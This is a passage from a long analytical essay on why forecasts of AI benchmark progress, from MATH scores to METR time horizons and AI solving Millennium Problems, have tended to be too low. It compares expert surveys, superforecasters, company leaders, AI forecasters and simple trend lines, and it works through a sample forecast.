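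That estimate comes from very small gains. The smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and one 15 times as large scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, a model would have to be about 10²⁶ times larger to gain another 33 points.

The trend roughly predicted the effect of model size. Extended to 540 billion parameters, the same line gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8% before its mathematical training. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Hendrycks and colleagues had trained their small models on MATH problems, while PaLM was given only four examples. But a forecast of 12.7% would have been sensible if developers had done nothing except build larger models.

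Hendrycks and colleagues said themselves that strong results would require better algorithms and not just more parameters. Forecasters had to guess how soon someone would find them. By September 2021, the evidence on each part of Minerva's method was thin or discouraging:

| Part of the method | Evidence by September 2021 | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Large general model | GPT-3 scored 5.2% | PaLM, 2022 |
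| Mathematical training | Helped small models, but not with every kind of text | Minerva, 2022 |
| Written reasoning | Lowered a small model's score from 6.9% to 5.3% | Papers showing that it helps, from the end of 2021 |
| Voting among answers | Only related work on computer code | Voting on answers, 2022 |

(Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper in March 2021 and revised it in November, so entrants may not have seen every result in it.)

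The evidence on mathematical training was mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters on about five million practice exercises, and it then did about as well on MATH as a model 130 times larger that had not been trained on them. When they also trained a small model on three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum, its score fell slightly, from 6.2% to 6.0%. They could not train GPT-3 on the exercises because OpenAI's service did not allow that much extra training. Forecasters therefore had no results for a large model with mathematical training.

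Hendrycks and colleagues found that having models write out their reasoning did not help, but they suspected this would change. They thought an early mistake was derailing the rest of the solution, and that writing out steps could help once models made fewer mistakes. Their suggestion was a reason to expect faster progress from better models than the trend with model size implied.

Prompts could also be improved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight sample problems with answers but no solutions, because the solutions took up too much space. The davinci-002 model scored 19.1% in 2022 with a prompt containing four problems and their full solutions. It was also a newer model, so the prompt accounts for only some of the difference in scores.

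To predict a score of 50% for June 2022, an entrant would have had to guess that two methods with poor results in small models would work in large ones, and that a laboratory would combine them and publish within nine months. That was too much to expect of anyone's median forecast, but it was more reasonable to expect entrants to give a 10% chance that researchers would find some large improvement.

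Minerva's result did not count on MMLU, so its methods cannot explain the miss there. Forecasters may also have underestimated how quickly general-purpose language models were improving.

### What earlier tests could have taught them

Lifland observed during the contest that the questions mainly tested how well entrants could turn a trend into a probability curve. For MATH, entrants had scores from only a few models, ranging from 3.0% to 6.9%.

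A reader of Steinhardt's 2022 review argued that such a poor record should have made the forecasts much wider. A model can score near zero because it understands nothing, or because it understands the questions but keeps failing at arithmetic. In the second case, its score can jump once it learns to do arithmetic and simple algebra reliably, because it can then solve many different problems. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight.

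He also suggested looking at how scores on other tests had changed in the first year after publication. His example was LAMBADA, which asks a system to predict the last word of a passage. The record score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as the record on MATH later did.

His figures are correct, and as with Minerva, most of the gain came from a change of method. In the original 2016 paper, the 7.3% came from guessing a random capitalised word from the passage, while language models scored about zero. A few months later, another team reached 49% by treating the test as a reading exercise in which the system picks its answer from the words in the passage.

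But a base rate requires the first-year results of every comparable test, including the forgotten ones, not just one example that somebody remembered because it resembled MATH. Scores on other tests have stayed flat, as SQuAD 2.0 scores did during the Metaculus tournament. Some of the material for a base rate already existed, since another reader mentioned a 2021 paper with a chart of tests AI systems had saturated.

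A good base rate would probably have changed the width of the forecast more than its median. If one new test in ten jumps as LAMBADA did, a forecaster should use something like the two-humped curve described above, with a median of 12.6%. That median would still have been 38 points too low in June 2022. The median would have been much higher only if most new tests jumped in their first year.

If this explanation is right, forecasts should be worst on new tests where scores are still near zero, and much better on established ones. Several later results fit this prediction. Forecasts were far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems and, before o3, on FrontierMath, when the best scores on both were still very low. Forecasts were much closer on the established tests in the Metaculus tournament.

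### Disbelief

One person told Steinhardt that MATH was pointless, and Steinhardt himself had worried that it was too far beyond the models' abilities. Lifland called it "an extremely challenging dataset" and expected slower progress than the Hypermind crowd did on every question about the pace of AI. Before Minerva, a commenter on an online forum predicted that no AI system would score above 90% on MATH without a calculator by 2030, because that would require "significant algorithmic improvements". The record passed 90% before the end of 2024.

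Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety all knew a lot about AI or forecasting, and all expected less progress on MATH than the crowd did. Lifland even thought that Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much. Their forecasts were no better than the crowd's, as we would expect if disbelief caused the error. The crowd was less sceptical, but it mistakenly expected most of the progress to come in the later years.

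Disbelief is hard to separate from a fair reading of the evidence. Published results in 2021 suggested that MATH would remain difficult for a long time, so a sceptic could have made a low forecast without any prejudice about what computers can do. How sceptics responded once the evidence changed is a better test of prejudice.

Some people changed their minds quickly. The forum commenter said he had "updated significantly" after Minerva, though he wanted to see how the model did on the hardest problems. Steinhardt, who had doubted that MATH scores could reach 50% by 2025, forecast about 73% for June 2023, slightly above the actual result.

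Forecasters changed their minds much less on a related question. According to another reader, the Metaculus forecast for the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from ten years away to seven after Minerva. AI systems performed at that level three years later. Forecasters corrected their MATH forecasts almost completely, but their forecast for this harder kind of mathematics, for which they had no comparable result, was still about four years too late.

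### Errors after the first contest

Later forecasts were far off even without any of Hypermind's faults. Cotra's 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon, published on the Planned Obsolescence blog, soon looked too low, although no software limited her curves. The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated scores on MATH, despite months of discussion. Bad information from organisers still caused errors, though, as on Cybench. Some of the low forecasts there also resembled the disbelief of 2021, since Epoch AI found respondents judging by how hard the tasks looked.

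New methods explain more of the later errors than of the first ones, such as the failure to predict the jump in FrontierMath scores that came with o3. If such jumps are rare and large, forecasters who don't expect one should usually be close or slightly too high, and occasionally far too low. On FrontierMath, forecasts were far too low before o3 and somewhat too high just after it.

The Metaculus tournament fits that pattern less well. Prieto found no obvious common cause for its largest misses, and none came from a paper published just before the deadline, as Minerva was. When forecasters were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The questions also covered chip prices and numbers of papers, so new methods in language modelling would not explain most of the overestimates. But the overestimates show that forecasters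 can be far too confident even when no breakthrough surprises them.

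## Whether the choice of forecasters explains the error

AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but slightly slower progress on some of the expert panel's questions in 2026. If low forecasts came from only one kind of forecaster, organisers could recruit other kinds. Forecasts by machine-learning researchers, biologists, company leaders and AI systems also help test whether low forecasts are limited to one group.

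### Machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about future milestones since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth survey, whose respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

One question was when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat. The expected date moved about four years later, although a Google system had solved four of the six Olympiad problems in the meantime.

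The researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the previous survey. Taken literally, the two medians mean that AI would beat people at every task in 2042 but solve a famous mathematical problem 12 years later. Perhaps the general question made respondents think about how fast AI is improving, and the mathematical one about how long people had failed to solve such problems.

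The sample could also explain the error. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. That may matter, since Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the forecasts too fast.

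Similar recruiting produced good forecasts in 2016. AI Impacts asked 352 experts for 90% intervals on when AI would reach various milestones, and by 2023 only one interval had clearly failed, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds by then. Planned Obsolescence adds that progress in games and robotics was slower than the 2016 respondents expected, while progress in language and programming was faster. The same experts made errors in opposite directions on different subjects, which is hard to explain by the choice of experts.

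### How far the mathematical results have been confirmed

The researchers' forecast of 2054 looks about 28 years too late, but how certain this is depends on which result one counts.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, and used 10,000 AI agents, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, said at a conference a week later that AI had solved a Millennium Problem. He had joined OpenAI in July, so his endorsement is not independent.

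Two months later, mathematicians had still not settled the matter. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a November review of AI in mathematics, lists the result as "to be confirmed" and credits both OpenAI's Astra and an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The origin of the idea is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released AI-assisted work on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. The dispute concerns how much of the idea came from the model, not whether the proof is correct.

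The survey question does not require a Millennium Problem, though, and other results are better established. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had written it.

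If the contributor's judgment is right, AI also reached an easier milestone, proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, less than three years after the 2023 survey. Researchers in that survey had expected it to take 22 years, according to VentureBeat.

The evidence on the many smaller results is more mixed:

- *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, counts 717 open problems. Of these, 103 are still open and 93 partly solved, which leaves at most 521 full solutions. These are mostly the papers' own claims, and many of the problems are recent.
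- Epoch AI's collection of 49 unsolved research problems, an offshoot of FrontierMath, gives a stricter count. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that ten have fallen, five to AI alone and five to people working with AI. The only solved problem in each of the two highest categories, "major advance" and "breakthrough", needed both. AI alone has therefore solved only problems that the collection rates as solid results or moderately interesting.

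AI has very probably solved a long-standing problem in mathematics decades before 2054, the median researcher's forecast, but AI's most famous result still awaits confirmation. A median of 2054 does not mean the researchers thought 2026 impossible. A forecaster with a wide enough distribution could have given it a probability of a few percent.

### Specialists in the subject of the test

AI Impacts' respondents knew a lot about AI but not necessarily much about mathematics. In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology experts, who knew the subject being tested but were not necessarily experts in AI. It asked them when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this only after 2030, but a model released in 2025 had done it by the time the study came out.

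Specialists know how hard a test is for people, and may assume that it is about as hard for AI. That would also explain why the mathematician on the expert panel doubted that language models could master complex mathematics. But the virology result comes from a single question, so it is weak evidence of how well biologists forecast in general.

Combining the two kinds of knowledge does not always reduce the error. In the 2022 tournament, experts initially forecast much higher spending on the largest training run than superforecasters did. According to a reader of Planned Obsolescence who went through the tournament's report, the experts lowered their forecasts after discussion by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million for the most expensive run in 2030. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the cost would probably pass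 $1 billion by 2025. If that prediction was even roughly right, the discussion moved the experts towards the superforecasters' less accurate forecast.

### How generalists use base rates

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened in the past, and then adjust it for the case at hand. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-authored the Forecasting Research Institute's panel study, described this process in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, using the panel's question about a Millennium Problem as one of his two examples.

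Mayland first read the rules and took "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had accepted the solution. The institute requires publication, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The only Millennium Problem solved so far, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to the award. For the question to resolve "yes" by 2027, somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, so he gave "yes" only a 2% chance.

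Then he looked for a base rate. The prizes date from 2000, but he put the average age of the problems at about 100 years. One of the seven has been solved, which is one solution per roughly 700 problem-years. With six left, that rate implies about a 0.9% chance of a solution in any given year, or 4% over five years, with or without AI.

Mayland gave a 40% chance for 2030, ten times the estimate from the base rate, and 80% for 2040. The largest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland suspected that some of these forecasters had never seen Hassabis's statement and that the two-year rule had lowered others' forecasts.

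The two groups' medians differed by 0.1 points, but opinions within each group varied far more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance for 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Choosing different experts could therefore change the 2040 answer by about 50 points, while replacing all of them with superforecasters would hardly have changed the 2030 answer.

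Forecasting from a base rate assumes that whatever produced the past events still works the same way. For most of the century that Mayland considered, only people were trying to solve these problems, so the historical rate is almost no guide to how a new kind of solver will do. Forecasts from base rates also lag when progress speeds up. Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 over four years. Its average gain is 3.75 a year, so a forecaster who relies on the average expects about 20 the next year, but continued doubling would give 32.

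Generalists can also use a growth rate as their base rate. Mayland's other example was the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024. He assumed it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% for 2027, more than three times his figure. Mayland thought the experts had given too little attention to factories and regulators. On the same panel, though, he expected more from AI in mathematics than the experts did.

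He also imagined how each forecast might fail. For the Millennium Problem, he thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. A forecaster who believes that should raise the forecast until the two errors seem equally likely.

Mayland reads the rules to mean that the question for 2027 will resolve "no" even if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, because the two years will not have passed. If so, his 2% forecast will score better than the median expert's 10%. The question for 2030 will be a fairer test of their views about AI.

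Astral Codex Ten suggests that the usual winning method in forecasting, making small adjustments to a base rate, may work less well for AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. Hassabis was either reasoning from a big idea or reporting work already under way.

### Company leaders

The record of individual forecasts by company leaders looks worse than Todd's rule of thumb, by which whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18:

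| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis: Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium Problem in about a year and a half | Early 2025 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026, unconfirmed |
| Elon Musk: AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Late 2024 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writing 90% of code by 2025 | Not stated | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 | Not stated | Missed |
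| Anthropic: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Open |

The three verdicts of "missed" come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports Musk's prediction, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes Anthropic's. Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean, among other things, systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

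By early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also records only whether a forecast met its deadline, so an event that came two months late counts the same as one that never came. Todd's rule concerns how late events are, so a leader could miss every deadline on the site and still satisfy it.

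Hassabis's forecast is the best of the group. His year and a half from early 2025 ended in mid-2026, about two months before OpenAI's claim. But the claim came from another company, and it will mean little if the proof fails. Todd counts Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, among the few who also expected AI to make rapid progress in mathematics. Todd notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

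Company leaders have an advantage over other forecasters because they see results before publication. Steinhardt stayed out of a Hypermind question in 2022 for that reason. Leaders also have an incentive to promise a lot to investors and customers. Todd's rule, that events take between one and three times as long as predicted, allows for this incentive, but it gives a very wide range for longer forecasts. Applied to Anthropic's forecast, which looked 18 to 24 months ahead, it puts the arrival of "powerful AI" between late 2026 and early 2031. Half the respondents to AI Digest's first survey expected human-level AI by 2030, so the rule hardly separates Anthropic's view from theirs.

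### Intervals that cannot all be right

Choosing different forecasters may also do little to correct intervals that are too narrow. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, found a way to detect this fault before any results were known. In late 2024 he asked visitors to his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for 90% intervals, for example on the share of programming contest participants that the best AI system would beat.

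Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no possible result on the programming question could have fallen inside more than half of the forecasters' intervals. For example, if three forecasters give 90% intervals of 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%, at least two will be wrong whatever the result. Carlini's readers could have avoided this by giving wider intervals, since even 0 to 100% was allowed.

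One such question does not prove that people were overconfident, because forecasters whose 90% intervals are well calibrated can still miss together on one question in ten. But Carlini saw the same pattern on all his questions. If at most about half the intervals can contain the result on each question, then at most about half will do so overall, instead of the 90% that good calibration requires.

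Carlini saw overconfidence both in readers who expected AI to take everyone's jobs and in readers who dismissed it as a fad. Recruiting more optimists or more sceptics would move the median but leave the intervals too narrow. AI Digest's respondents also volunteered online at about the same time, and their intervals were about the right width. But they were forecasting only a year ahead and saw the current record beside each question. Carlini's questions for 2027 and 2030 are still open, so it is too early to say whether his readers' forecasts were also too low.

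### AI systems as forecasters

Contests could also use AI systems as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks these systems probably now match superforecasters on ForecastBench. Half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting and betting sites. Computers generate the rest from public data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's data, the strongest AI system on the questions from forecasting sites was Cassi, but its lead over the superforecasters was small enough to be chance (p = 0.41).

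The company Good Judgment objected to the comparison before the July announcement. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions favour whoever can collect the most data. Developers also enter many systems, so one might outscore the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would address the first objection.

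Dominus raises a different problem. On questions from forecasting sites, entrants see the site's current probability, which most call the market price. They can do quite well by copying it. The scores below, from August 2026, run from 50 for always answering 50% to 100 for perfect foresight:

| Forecaster | Score on questions with a market price |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI systems, without the price | 51.5 |
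| The same systems, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

When they weren't given the market price, ForecastBench's own systems did barely better than answering 50% every time. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters saw the price too, so comparing them with the AI systems is fair in that respect.

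An AI forecaster that stays close to the crowd's probability will repeat the crowd's errors. Astral Codex Ten lists forecasting AI progress among the tasks at which AI forecasters are unproven. According to the blog, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result within months.

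Some specialists consulted for the blog see no special problem, because the underestimates since 2022 may amount to one large error. In that case, future errors should include both overestimates and underestimates. Others think the usual forecasting methods work badly on AI.

According to the institute's researchers, an AI forecaster that starts by assuming slow progress can't be corrected by telling it to assume that people who expect very fast progress are right. The system then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies for each.

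## Whether trend lines have beaten people

Replacing forecasters with a trend line fitted to past scores only makes sense if the trend line's errors are smaller. There are few direct comparisons, and neither people nor trend lines have consistently been more accurate on AI benchmarks.

### Two simple rules in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the XPT's participants with two simple rules on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. One rule predicted no change and the other continued the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

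These results cover all subjects, including nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where many of the quantities changed slowly or not at all. On the AI questions, the no-change rule must have failed badly. The record on MATH was 50.3% when the tournament began and probably in the high 80s when the question resolved, so predicting no change would have been more than 35 points too low, while the domain experts' median was less than 10 points too low. On MMLU, the record rose from 67.5% to at least 86.4%, so the rule would have missed by at least 18.9 points. It would also have wrongly predicted no Olympiad gold medal.

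The experts probably beat the trend rule on MATH. The log-odds line through the two scores available in July 2022, starting in March 2021, reaches 98% by mid-2024. If the result was 88%, the line was 10 points too high and the experts were 8 points too low. In log-odds, the line's error was about 2.0 and the experts' was 0.6.

### Four benchmark questions

Four other questions allow a comparison. For MATH, the human forecasts come from Steinhardt and the forecasters at Hypermind and Metaculus, and the trend forecasts come from the four straight lines through the record scores. For the other three tests, the human forecasts come from AI Digest's survey respondents, and the trend forecasts come from Pimpale and colleagues, who published them a few weeks after the survey closed.

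| Question | No change | Trend | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 83% to 100% | 64% to 74% | 69.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

People's forecasts were clearly closer than the trend line on MATH and RE-Bench, although the trend forecast for RE-Bench relied on results from simple set-ups. The trend was 4 points closer on Cybench and 1 point closer on SWE-bench Verified, differences too small to matter. The errors on those two tests may be so similar because most respondents were extrapolating in their heads, though some who forecast Cybench ignored the trend.

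The no-change rule came last on the three tests for 2025. On MATH its forecast was 19 points too low, but the two trend lines that started in August 2021 were further off, at 25 and 30 points too high. The rule is exactly right when scores stop rising, as they did on SQuAD 2.0 during the Metaculus tournament.

### A time horizon in 2026

The expert panel's question about METR's 80% time horizon shows how much a trend forecast depends on the period and the starting point. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. By 31 December, it would reach 3.4 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, or 6.0 hours if it doubled every 4.2 months, close to the faster pace since 2024.

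The median expert's forecast was also 3.4 hours. This is only a coincidence of arithmetic unless panelists say otherwise, and another of their answers counts against the idea that they applied the older trend. The seven-month line reaches 8 hours in September 2027, but the median expert expected that only in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years. The experts therefore seem to have expected the old pace to hold until December and then to slow sharply. (The two medians may come from different people, so few individual panelists may have held exactly this view.)

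The starting point matters as much as the doubling time:

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.0 hours |
| 1.5 hours on 20 February | 4.2 hours | 8.2 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.7 hours | 11.2 hours |

The second row allows for the time between a system's release and METR's measurement of it. METR fits its trend to release dates, so if the record-holder came out two months before the survey, the line should start at that release date. The third row starts from the Mythos preview and probably overstates the December horizon, because Mythos was well above the previous trend and slower progress often follows records that far above trend. A line fitted to the whole series would give Mythos less influence.

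The question closes on 31 December, so its result is not yet known. In August, the Mythos preview was still the latest entry on METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and Todd's forecast of 6 were both still possible.

METR's next update came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That makes a result near the faster trend line more likely than one near the panel's medians.

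Cotra's 24-hour forecast of the 50% time horizon was above the trend line but soon looked too low. In January 2026, she calculated that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised that to 24 because she could not tell whether progress had sped up. A four-month doubling time from the same starting point gives about 35 hours. By March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

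A trend line can also fail without any human adjustment. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task that the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated that Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had almost saturated their tests, so they could not rule out anything from 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes exceeds the 2028 forecast.

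### Todd's two errors

Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress in his forecasts from early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. The faster pace lasted, and he thinks he should also have allowed more for further acceleration.

The possible error from such a compromise grows with lead time. Over 18 months, a time horizon grows about 6-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 20-fold with a 4.2-month one. A forecaster who takes the midpoint in doublings expects 11-fold growth, which is 45% too low if the faster trend continues and 80% too high if the slower one returns. That may be a sensible median for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, but her interval should then include both. In Todd's two clear misses, the actual results were far above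 his intervals.

His other error was to measure gains in percentage points. He now thinks that on a test where scores are still low, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. If a record rises from 2.5% to 5% in six months, extending the trend in percentage points gives 10% after another year, while extending it as a ratio gives 20%. Log-odds give 18%.

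Two years after the 5% score, doubling every six months would give 80%, a constant gain in log-odds would give 48%, and a constant gain in points would give 15%. Todd's correction therefore suits new tests with low scores, such as the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, but its forecasts would be too high once a test reaches the middle of its range.

Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. His forecast of 6 hours for METR's horizon, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours, matches the 4.2-month line. It is too early to say whether the correction worked, because the METR question and most of his others are still open.

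### What a forecaster can add to a trend line

A forecaster may know about systems that have no published score yet. Steinhardt knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and in 2026 METR staff saw scores for unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October of that year. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the staff found that an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including the unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

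The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems.) A trend line fitted only to public scores could therefore have been too flat.

But few contest entrants have such access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Well-informed people could also still forecast badly. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

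Forecasters can also consider what laboratories are working on. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster would therefore extend the trend on a programming test with some confidence, but would not apply it to a test of research judgment.

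The difference in level can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from internal data that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures put the length of task that agents complete half the time at no more than a few hours, while METR had measured at least 16 hours for Mythos in May.

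Knowing a test's ceiling also helps forecasters. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so a trend line that reaches 40 hours may predict a figure that METR could never publish with confidence. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. A person can allow for this uncertainty, but a line fitted to the central estimates treats the model's 12 hours as exact.

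### A forecast that combines the two

Suppose a panelist named Irene answers the METR question on 20 April 2026, when the record is 1.5 hours. She counts in doublings so that equal steps represent equal ratios. Her weights below are invented for illustration.

She starts with the two trend lines and gives the faster one 70% of the weight because it fits the last two years better. She then adds half a doubling because she thinks a developer already has a much stronger system that METR has not yet measured. She subtracts a quarter of a doubling because METR, which says on its tracking page that it skips some releases, may measure few systems before December.

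Finally, she averages her answer with the median expert's, giving her own twice the weight. In the XPT, the median of many forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, which is a reason to include other people. But averaging helps most when one forecast is too high and the other too low. On MATH in 2023, the average of Hypermind's 64.1% and the lowest trend line's 83% was within 4 points of the result, closer than either forecast. On Cybench, averaging would not have improved on the trend alone, because both forecasts were too low.

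| Step | Doublings from 1.5 hours | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slower line | 1.20 | 3.4 hours |
| Faster line | 1.99 | 6.0 hours |
| Weighted average of the lines | 1.76 | 5.1 hours |
| Stronger system not yet measured | +0.50 | 7.2 hours |
| Few measurements before December | −0.25 | 6.0 hours |
| Average with the median expert | 1.73 | 5.0 hours |

Irene still needs an interval. She allows a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings for the choice of trend (half the gap between the lines), 0.5 for the timing of releases, and 0.5 for noise in METR's measurements. If these errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.8 doublings, which gives an 80% interval from 2.4 to 10 hours. The choice of trend alone would have given 3.5 to 7 hours, which is much too narrow when one new system can settle the question.

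She could also worry about the human completion times that METR's scale depends on. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) repeated the analysis with those times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Irene can mostly ignore that shift, because the question resolves on METR's own figures and an error common to old and new systems cancels out. A 10% change in the doubling time matters more, since it would move the faster line's forecast from 6.0 hours to between 5.3 and 7.0.

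Her answer also depends on her judgment about the trends. Giving 70% of the weight to the slower line would lower her final median from 5.0 hours to 4.3. She would also have to revise her forecast within weeks, because the new record of 3.1 hours on 8 May was at the 20th percentile of her forecast for December. About a fifth of her probability was therefore on results that were no longer possible.

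## How question wording and test choice affect the measured error

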